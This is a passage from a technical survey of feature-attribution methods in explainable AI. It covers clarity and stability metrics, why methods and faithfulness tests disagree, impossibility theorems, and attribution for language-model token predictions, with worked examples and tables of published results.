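Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measure sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If v_1 to v_d are the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, and V is their sum, then

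sparseness = 1 − 2·Σ (v_k / V)·(d − k + 0.5)/d

Equal scores give 0. A single non-zero score among d features gives 1 − 1/d, which is close to 1 for an image but only 0.67 for three features.

The table shows both measures for attributions for the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1).

| Attribution | Complexity (lower is clearer) | Sparseness (higher is clearer) |
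|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5), from the gradient | 0 | 0.67 |
| (0.125, 0.125, 0.25), from Expected Gradients | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), from Integrated Gradients | 1.10 | 0 |

The gradient's attribution is as clear as possible, but it leaves out 1 of the 1.5 units of output. The attribution (0, 0, 1.5) gets the same two values, although it exaggerates the effect of x3 threefold.

Samek and colleagues used the compressed heatmap's file size, which also depends on how the scores are arranged. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels leaves its complexity and sparseness unchanged but makes the file much larger. A heatmap with the same score everywhere has the highest possible complexity under Bhatt and colleagues' definition, yet it compresses to a very small file. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that the entropy measure is convenient to compute but may not match what people mean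 by complexity.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* also describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez that involves the model. It counts how many of the top-ranked features one must keep for the model's expected error to stay within a set tolerance. In the running example, suppose removed features become 0 and the tolerance is 0. With the ranking x1, x3, x2, keeping the first two features restores the output of 1.5, while the ranking x1, x2, x3 requires all three. The score depends on whether the ranking is right as well as on how short it is, so the measure mixes clarity with faithfulness.

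### When clear heatmaps are also faithful

In Samek and colleagues' comparison of three methods, those with clearer heatmaps were also more faithful. The table shows the average file size of each method's ImageNet heatmaps in two image formats.

| Method | PNG file | JPEG file |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 154 KB | 13 KB |
| Deconvolution | 164 KB | 18 KB |
| Sensitivity (size of the gradient) | 177 KB | 22 KB |

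The methods ranked in the same order on both collections of scenes and in the removal test. LRP's files were 13% smaller than those for sensitivity as PNGs and 41% smaller as JPEGs, so the size of its advantage depends on the format.

Noise probably explains the agreement between clarity and faithfulness. Scattered noise makes a heatmap harder to compress and also ranks irrelevant regions too high, so a noisy method scores worse on both measures. But removing noise is only one way to make a heatmap clearer. An edge detector also produces a clean outline of a dog, but that outline doesn't depend on the network's decision and would be the same if the network had answered "cat".

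Faithful attributions can also look diffuse. Suppose a model sums 100 features, each equal to 1 and with a coefficient of 0.01. The output is 1 and each feature contributes 0.01, so the correct attribution has a complexity of 4.61 and a sparseness of 0. Keeping only ten of the scores lowers the complexity to 2.30 and raises the sparseness to 0.90, but the attribution accounts for only a tenth of the output. Samek and colleagues recognize that such cases occur, since the overall statistics of an image can reveal its class without any local evidence. The detectors of AI-generated photographs in the previous section, which relied on traces of file compression, are a likely example.

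Combining attributions can create a conflict between faithfulness and clarity. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average of several attributions is at least as close to the ideal attribution as the individual attributions are on average. But averaging can also increase complexity. If one method returns (−1, 0) and another returns (0, 1), each has a complexity of 0, while their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum complexity for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose moving towards the average only while complexity falls, which may mean giving up some of the reduction in error from averaging.

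### Networks with sparser attributions

Clarity also depends on the network. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, which alters each training example slightly to make the network's error as large as possible. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average sparseness of Integrated Gradients attributions by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Penalizing large weights, a more traditional way to simplify a model, raised sparseness by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points.

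Their analysis of one-layer models suggests that this happens because an adversary can easily exploit features that are only weakly related to the label. Adversarial training therefore pushes the coefficients of these features, and with them their Integrated Gradients scores, towards zero.

The clearer heatmap describes a different network, as with Erion and colleagues' training penalty. A developer who wants simple explanations could still reasonably choose to train such a network.

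### Stability under small changes

People may distrust an explanation that changes completely when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution a within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

They suggest that low sensitivity is a kind of simplicity. Like clarity, it is easy to achieve with a useless explanation, because an attribution that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0.

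Yeh and colleagues tested whether SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, makes them less sensitive to small input changes but increases their infidelity. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting how the output changes when the input is perturbed. The table shows sensitivity and infidelity before and after smoothing, and lower is better for both.

| Data and method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
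|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, gradient times input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

They scaled every attribution to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so two unrelated heatmaps would be about 1.41 apart. Changing the input by at most 0.1 per pixel moved the unsmoothed ImageNet heatmaps fairly close to that distance. Each maximum is the largest distance found in 50 random changes, so the true values may be higher.

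Smoothing never made infidelity worse in these tests, but on ImageNet it halved max-sensitivity while barely changing infidelity. The attribution with the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, which Yeh and colleagues had optimized for that measure, also had the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33.

### Why moderate smoothing can help

Yeh and colleagues give a small example in which a function of two features alternates between rising with one and rising with the other. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9) and (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). The first gradient gives the second feature no importance, yet raising that feature from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging gradients over a wide area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and predicts this change correctly.

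They also prove a general limit:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C2 / (1 − 2·√C1) · (average infidelity nearby)

C1 is small if the model's response to a perturbation varies little between neighbouring inputs compared with the errors of their attributions. C2 is at most 1, and it is small if those errors tend to cancel. With C1 = 0.01 and C2 = 0.5, for example, smoothing leaves at most 62.5% of the average infidelity nearby. The limit requires C1 to be below 1/4. (The theorem as printed allows values up to 1/√2, which would make the denominator negative.)

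Smoothing helps when the attribution fluctuates more than the model does. If the model itself behaves differently on neighbouring inputs, averaging hides the difference. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the tension is between describing the model at x and describing it over a neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

### When the model is what changes

The running example shows how a stability test can penalize a correct attribution. Moving from (0.55, 0.55, 1) to (0.45, 0.45, 1) lowers the output only from 1.5 to 1.4, but the gradient jumps from (0, 0, 0.5) to (1, 1, 0.5). The jump is correct because the function is flat in x1 and x2 on one side of the border and sloped on the other. Integrated Gradients changes only from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.45, 0.5) because it averages the gradient over the path from the reference.

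In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that standard stability tests often count a change in the model's response as a fault in the attribution. The network can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half the altered copies when random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

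Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares attributions only for inputs that are close to the original and have a similar logit for the predicted class. To find such inputs, they train a separate generator for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

One study compared well-trained and badly trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An ordinary sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the better CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

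Kiourti and colleagues are right that the standard tests mix the stability of the attribution with that of the model. Their replacement is less convincing, because a ranking that stays the same across networks could be consistently wrong, and two inputs can have the same output for different reasons. In the running example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both give 1.5, but x1 contributes most of it in the first case and x2 in the second. Their experiments also allow logits to differ by up to 5, which is enough to multiply the odds of one class against another by almost 150.

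SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their tests but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, so they asked whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. The low correlation may be partly because SmoothGrad returns coefficients, while faithfulness correlation favours contributions.

### Scoring several properties at once

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, compared methods on several properties for climate researchers. Their networks looked at a simulated map of one year's temperatures and predicted the decade it came from. To put different metrics on one scale, they calculated how far each method improved on a random map:

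skill = (method's score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

A skill of 0 means the method is no better than random, and a skill of 1 is perfect. For example, a large map of random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a sparseness of about 0.33, so a method with a sparseness of 0.6 would have a skill of 0.4.

No method was best on every measure. For a fully connected network, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP's basic rule were the most faithful, with skill scores of up to 0.6. Their heatmaps also tended to be sparser than those from plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Gradients and SmoothGrad did better on a test of whether the heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized.

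All the methods had robustness skill scores between 0.85 and 0.93 relative to random maps. Bommer and colleagues designed these maps to violate each property as badly as possible, so the methods could easily beat them. Averaging over noisy copies did not significantly improve robustness for this network, though it did help gradients on a convolutional network. In most of Yeh and colleagues' tests, averaging improved robustness.

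The clearest trade-off appeared on the convolutional network. LRP with the usual mix of rules across layers was the most robust method and gave less complex heatmaps, but it lost the basic rule's faithfulness.

The results also depended on the metric. Gradients and SmoothGrad had negative skill on faithfulness correlation but positive skill on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. Bommer and colleagues attribute the poor correlation scores to the difference between a network's sensitivity to a pixel and that pixel's contribution. For clarity, the Gini index distinguished methods from random maps but entropy barely did, so they recommend the Gini index for noisy climate data.

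### Whether clearer maps help people

Clarity is meant to help readers, so the best test is whether people who see clearer maps understand the model better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) measured how well people could predict a classifier's answers after seeing its attributions in three realistic settings. Attributions helped "sometimes, but not always", and did not help on ImageNet.

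The researchers then tested whether the heatmaps' scores could explain the results. Faithfulness, as measured by deletion, predicted usefulness poorly, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. Excessive complexity did not explain the failure on ImageNet either. The researchers estimated complexity by compression, which agrees well with people's ratings of how complex natural photographs are but may not capture how complex a heatmap looks.

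Another possible reason is that heatmaps leave out too much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes the same experiments, describes attributions as showing "where" to look. If two dog breeds differ in fur texture, even a sharp heatmap of the fur doesn't show which texture the network detected.

Yeh and colleagues' small study with bird and frog pictures gives more support to faithfulness, but only when faithfulness improves by a large amount. SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still did no better than chance. They usually answered correctly only with the attribution whose infidelity was 0.

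In many studies, participants give opinions about explanations instead of predicting the model's output. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure plausibility more than understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a more informative design. It deliberately varies how correct the attributions are and has participants predict the model's output. A similar experiment could isolate the effect of clarity by showing people equally faithful heatmaps that differ in complexity.

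Correcting a model's mistakes may be harder than predicting its answers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomized study in which clinicians worked with a systematically biased model. Explanations did not offset the model's harm to their decisions.

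## Why methods and tests disagree

Attribution methods often rank the features differently for the same decision. Faithfulness tests are meant to show which ranking to trust, but different tests give the best scores to different methods. Much of the disagreement, both among methods and among tests, comes from measuring different quantities under the same name.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods.

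Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top k features that two attributions share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both, and rank correlation compares how the two attributions order a whole set of features.

Two correct attributions can score very badly on these measures. In the lender's linear model, the coefficients for missed payments, income and open loans have sizes 4, 0.5 and 1, while the contributions measured from zero have sizes 0, 3 and 1. The two rankings are exact reverses, so their rank correlation is −1, even though both attributions describe the model correctly.

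Krishna and colleagues found the same split when they compared six methods on records of criminal defendants and loan applicants. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also returns coefficients, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also returns contributions. Every coefficient method disagreed strongly with every contribution method.

Agreement between methods also depends on what counts as a feature. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same superpixels and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

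The agreement measures need a random control, just as removal tests do. The defendant data has seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. For news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 of about 44 words. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, but random rankings would average only about 0.02.

One study showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

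### Different scores for a known function

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement reflects what the methods measure, not how well they measure it. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples generated from a known formula:

y = x1 + x2 + x3² + x4 + noise

On average, x1 is 0, x2 is 2, x3 is 0.5 and x4 is 0.4. No feature's effect depends on another, so there is no shared credit to divide. The table gives the exact scores for the noise-free formula at the input (0.5, 2, 1.5, 1).

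| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zeros | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the means | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values, averaged over the data | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Feature x2 is the second most important when measured from zero but the least important when measured from the mean, because this input has an average x2. Koenen and Wright found the same shift in their trained network. Contrary to their description, gradient times input gives the expected contributions from zero only for the linear terms. It assigns 4.5 to the squared term, which adds 2.25 to the output.

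Their diagnosis also explains why some comparisons find more agreement than others. The score for x2 is x2 when measured from zero and x2 − 2 when measured from the mean. Across many inputs, these two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, even though they can rank x2 differently for any single input. On the defendant data, Koenen and Wright found high correlations across inputs among the methods that do not return plain gradients, despite the conflicting ranks.

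However, an additive formula leaves out disagreements over interactions. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, methods that use the same reference can still divide one unit of output differently between x1 and x2.

### Each method as a local approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods each fit a linear function to the network around the input and return that function's weights. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and the error they minimize.

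| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Points between zero and the input | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Points just short of the input | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| LIME | Masks, weighted by distance | Outputs |
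| KernelSHAP | Masks, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |

For SmoothGrad, the error is the average of ‖∇f(x + e) − w‖² over the noise e. The mean minimizes average squared error, so the best w is the average gradient, which SmoothGrad returns. For Integrated Gradients, one multiplies every feature by a factor that runs from 0 to 1 and takes the gradient with respect to the factors. By the chain rule, that gradient is x_i·∂f/∂x_i for feature i, and its average along the line from zero to x is the Integrated Gradients score with a reference of zero.

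Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least d.

In the running example, with features between 0 and 1 and error measured as the absolute difference, d is 0.25. The equal-weight LIME fit achieves this, with an error of 0.25 at every mask. The gradient corresponds to the local function 1 + 0.5·x3, which is exact when x1 + x2 is at least 1 but off by 1 when x1 and x2 are both 0.

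The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The definition of d means that every linear function has an error of at least d at some point, so the proof only needs a neighbourhood that contains such a point, and that neighbourhood may not be of interest to anyone.

Researchers trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A test therefore tends to favour methods that describe the network's behaviour under similar changes to the input, so tests that change the input differently can rank the same methods differently.

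For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the weights of a linear model, such as SmoothGrad. This favors coefficients over contributions, and they acknowledge that a small change to the error function would make Integrated Gradients recover the weights too. Their argument against masks is better. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so masking x by replacing 1 with 0 doesn't change the output, although the function is steep at x = 1.

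### When tests reverse the order

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined how consistently removal tests rank attribution methods. The study used one CIFAR-10 network, the dataset's 10,000 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the network.

In one study, gradient times input did best when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour. With random colours, DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several references, did best. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input doing worst.

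Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the average colour destroys little information. Second, some methods return negative scores for evidence against a class. Removing that evidence should raise the class's probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, these methods did beat random order. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would avoid this limit.

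The ranking also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this consistency as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more consistency than chance. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any test was 0.48, and without the easily ranked edge detector it was 0.37. The averages over 10,000 images were precise, so a test can compare methods well on average and still be a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for one photograph.

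A strong positive correlation between two tests can mean that they conflict. For DeepSHAP, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) from removing the top-ranked pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with the AOPC from removing the bottom-ranked pixels first. A high AOPC is good in the first test and bad in the second, so the two tend to disagree. This is probably because some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed first.

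Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that tests *can* be unreliable, since they studied only one network.

### What the large comparisons found

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran a much larger comparison called LATEC. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three clarity. They used images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three network architectures for each. This produced 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 metric scores.

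The table shows how some methods ranked on images under five of the faithfulness metrics, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). IROF is a removal test that deletes whole superpixels.

| Method | Pixel flipping | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| LRP | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Attention filtered by relevance | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 6 |

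Filtered attention ranks first under pixel flipping and ROAD but next to last under IROF. Pixel flipping replaced features with black, insertion with a blur and IROF with the average colour, so part of the conflict may come from the masking operator. Filtered attention also works only on transformers, while most other methods' scores include convolutional networks as well. This complicates the comparison because, as Edin and colleagues showed, raw removal scores are not comparable across networks.

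Klein and colleagues also measured how often the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than expected by chance. On images, this happened in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT. Agreement on a method's rank does not mean the method is good, since the faithfulness metrics mostly agreed that KernelSHAP was near the bottom. The three clarity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but they rated Grad-CAM's compact heatmaps as complex because they do not account for where the pixels are.

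The biggest reversal was between types of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images, 14.7 out of 17, and the best on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14. Resolution may explain much of this. On images, LIME had to give one score to each 16-by-16-pixel block, while several metrics removed much smaller groups of pixels. On point clouds, it scored every point separately. LIME was also much more competitive on ImageNet in Danese and colleagues' tests.

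Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it "consistently" ranks near the top for faithfulness and stability. Their results support this for images but not for point clouds, where its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly below the middle. The results for three-dimensional scans are hard to interpret because three of the faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically. That ranking nearly matches the order in which the paper lists the methods, so it looks more like a product of tie-breaking than a real result.

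Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared 14 methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Unlike LATEC, their study includes a random control. They also added a metric that counts how many top-ranked pixels one must remove from an image before its prediction changes.

In both studies, faithfulness metrics measured different things, and a more elaborate method was not always better. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP did not necessarily beat DeepLIFT, which takes less compute. In LATEC, a version of DeepSHAP had a better average faithfulness rank than DeepLIFT on images (4.8 against 7.5) but a worse one on point clouds (8.2 against 5.8).

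Two studies seem to disagree about whether results carry over to new data. Gevaert and colleagues found that results on one dataset may not hold on another, while Klein and colleagues found similar rankings across datasets and architectures of the same type, except for LRP and methods like Grad-CAM. The difference may come from the studies' designs, since Gevaert and colleagues used images ranging from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels, and Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion to data with similar dimensions and characteristics.

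Yeh and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues had reached opposite conclusions about whether SmoothGrad's averaging improves faithfulness. In LATEC, it made no substantial difference.

Some comparisons are also uneven because they apply methods, such as Grad-CAM and plain gradients, at different layers of the network. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) therefore compares methods at the same layers.

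### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Better metrics would not remove every problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about what a model does when one feature changes within a small range around its actual value. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

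A one-feature example shows the problem. The input is x = 1, the reference is 0, and the question is whether the output rises or falls as x goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Consider two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x, which rises throughout.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, and then falls with a slope of −1.

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so the score is 1 for both by completeness. Any rule that uses only the score must therefore return "rising" with the same probability p for both. It is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a rule that did not use the model at all.

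The theorem extends this to many features and to any pair of behaviours that someone might want to tell apart. It has three premises:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP qualify.
- The reference includes values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a wide choice of behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks are rich enough.

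Under these premises, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting the behaviour of interest when it is present, and specificity is its chance of ruling out the behaviour when it is absent. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class.

A particular trained network may be far from the theorem's worst case, so the theorem does not show that SHAP is no better than a coin toss on every network. It also does not show that the scores are wrong as contributions. In the example, x does contribute 1 in both models, but it is a mistake to infer a slope from that number.

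Gradients escape the theorem because they are not complete, and for small enough changes they give the right answer. How small depends on the model, since a ReLU network's gradient is exact only as far as the nearest border between linear regions. (Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with one distance for a whole class of models, which requires every model in the class to be nearly linear over that distance.)

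The paper also considers average cases. Take f(x) = a·x² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and references of 0.8 and −0.8. A complete method gives a score of 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ for about 31% of models, which fits the paper's stated range of 25% to 50%. But that range needs an extra condition. With 0.8 as the only reference, the signs differ for only 2% of models, because the reference is close to the input and on the same side of zero.

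### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like the worst case by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10% of their range and measured how well each method's attributions predicted whether increasing the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

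The experiments use a cruder rule than the theorem allows. For the first question, the rule is to predict that the output will rise if the score is above some threshold. It would often fail even on a linear model, where a contribution measured from the mean has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the feature is below average. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its mean would give the coefficient exactly.

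The same reasoning may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum rather than its mean. No feature can be below its minimum, so in a linear model a feature's score never has the opposite sign to its coefficient.

Knowing more about the model also makes an attribution more useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how much an explanation narrows down the functions a model could be computing. Common explanations are uninformative with weak or no assumptions about the model, but become informative if one can assume it is simple or robust to small changes. If someone knew that the two models in the example had to be linear, a score of 1 would rule out model B.

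Another impossibility result concerns correlated features across many models. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a ranking cannot put such features in a definite order, be faithful to each model and stay the same across models all at once. Two faithful attributions may therefore disagree simply because they explain different, equally accurate models.

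### Asking the model directly

Given their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and testing it by running the model. For example, to find out whether a watermark matters, one can alter its pixels many times and see whether the output changes.

They calculate how many runs this takes if the output can change by at most L per unit of a feature. Suppose the output departs from its usual value by at least ε somewhere within a range of width δ. It cannot rise and fall faster than L allows, so the departure covers a width of about 2ε/L. A random point in the range lands on it with probability 2ε/(L·δ), and the chance of finding it in n runs is

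1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of success, so five runs have a 92% chance of finding the effect. If the effect appears only for certain combinations of ten features, the chance per run falls to 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. A 90% chance of finding the effect then requires roughly 20,000 runs.

These are worst-case figures, and a real network may need far fewer runs. But the number of runs needed for exhaustive testing grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing this way is practical for a watermark of a few pixels but not for a whole photograph. An attribution can still help narrow the test to a few features.

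Direct testing also requires choosing how to change the input. Making a watermark slightly lighter and replacing it with the surrounding background are different experiments, and the network's output may change in one but not the other.

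## Attributions for language models

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a long answer contains many decisions, each with its own attribution. The features are the tokens in the prompt and those generated so far. Researchers may instead score activations inside the model.

### Choosing what to explain

At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. If h is the model's final internal state and W_y is the weight vector for token y, the logit is h·W_y. Explaining this number alone shows why a token was likely, but people usually want to know why the model chose it over a particular alternative. The target is then a difference between two logits:

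logit(chosen) − logit(alternative) = h·(W_chosen − W_alternative)

Suppose a prompt forbids commas, but the model writes one where "and" would have been correct. The word "land" might add 3 to the logits for both the comma and "and", while the word "commas" adds 1 to the comma's logit and 2.5 to the logit for "and". Attributing the comma's logit alone gives "land" the highest score and makes "commas" look like evidence for the mistake. Attributing the comma's logit minus the logit for "and" gives "land" a score of 0 and "commas" a score of −1.5, which correctly shows that the instruction pushed against the comma.

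Methods that did well on classifiers can fail on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared token attributions for Llama 3.1 8B. In the first test, the researchers replaced the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. In the second, they did the same to all the other tokens. The score in the table is the area under the probability curve from the second test minus the area under the curve from the first, so higher is better.

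| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes, did worse than random on two of the three tasks. Attention weights beat gradients on all three, but DeYoung and colleagues found that gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness for text classifiers. The best-performing method was developed by the researchers who ran the comparison. It propagates the chosen token's weight vector backwards through the model in a single pass, using the same softmax approximation as AttnLRP. The comparison of token scores does not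 include AttnLRP.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Jantsch and colleagues removed the same number of tokens for every method. Some other tests don't, and Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how badly this can distort a comparison. They examined two measures by Zhao and Shan that treat attribution scores as probabilities. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and gets zeros otherwise. If D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the altered text, and D0 is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

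soft sufficiency = max(0, D0 − D) / D0

Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with a probability equal to its score and reports D/D0. Higher is better for both measures.

A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, so it preserves the prediction more easily. The table shows soft sufficiency for Llama on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. Value zeroing sets each token's representation to zero in turn.

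| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept about four times as many words as most of them.

Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.25. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The order of the scores stays the same, and with π = 0.4 the test keeps 40% of the words on average for every method. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. For long answers, they run it at every fifth generated token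 and average the results.

With this control, no method was clearly best, but random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral. They averaged 0.427 on one model, where the other methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, and 0.365 on the other, where the range was 0.419 to 0.467.

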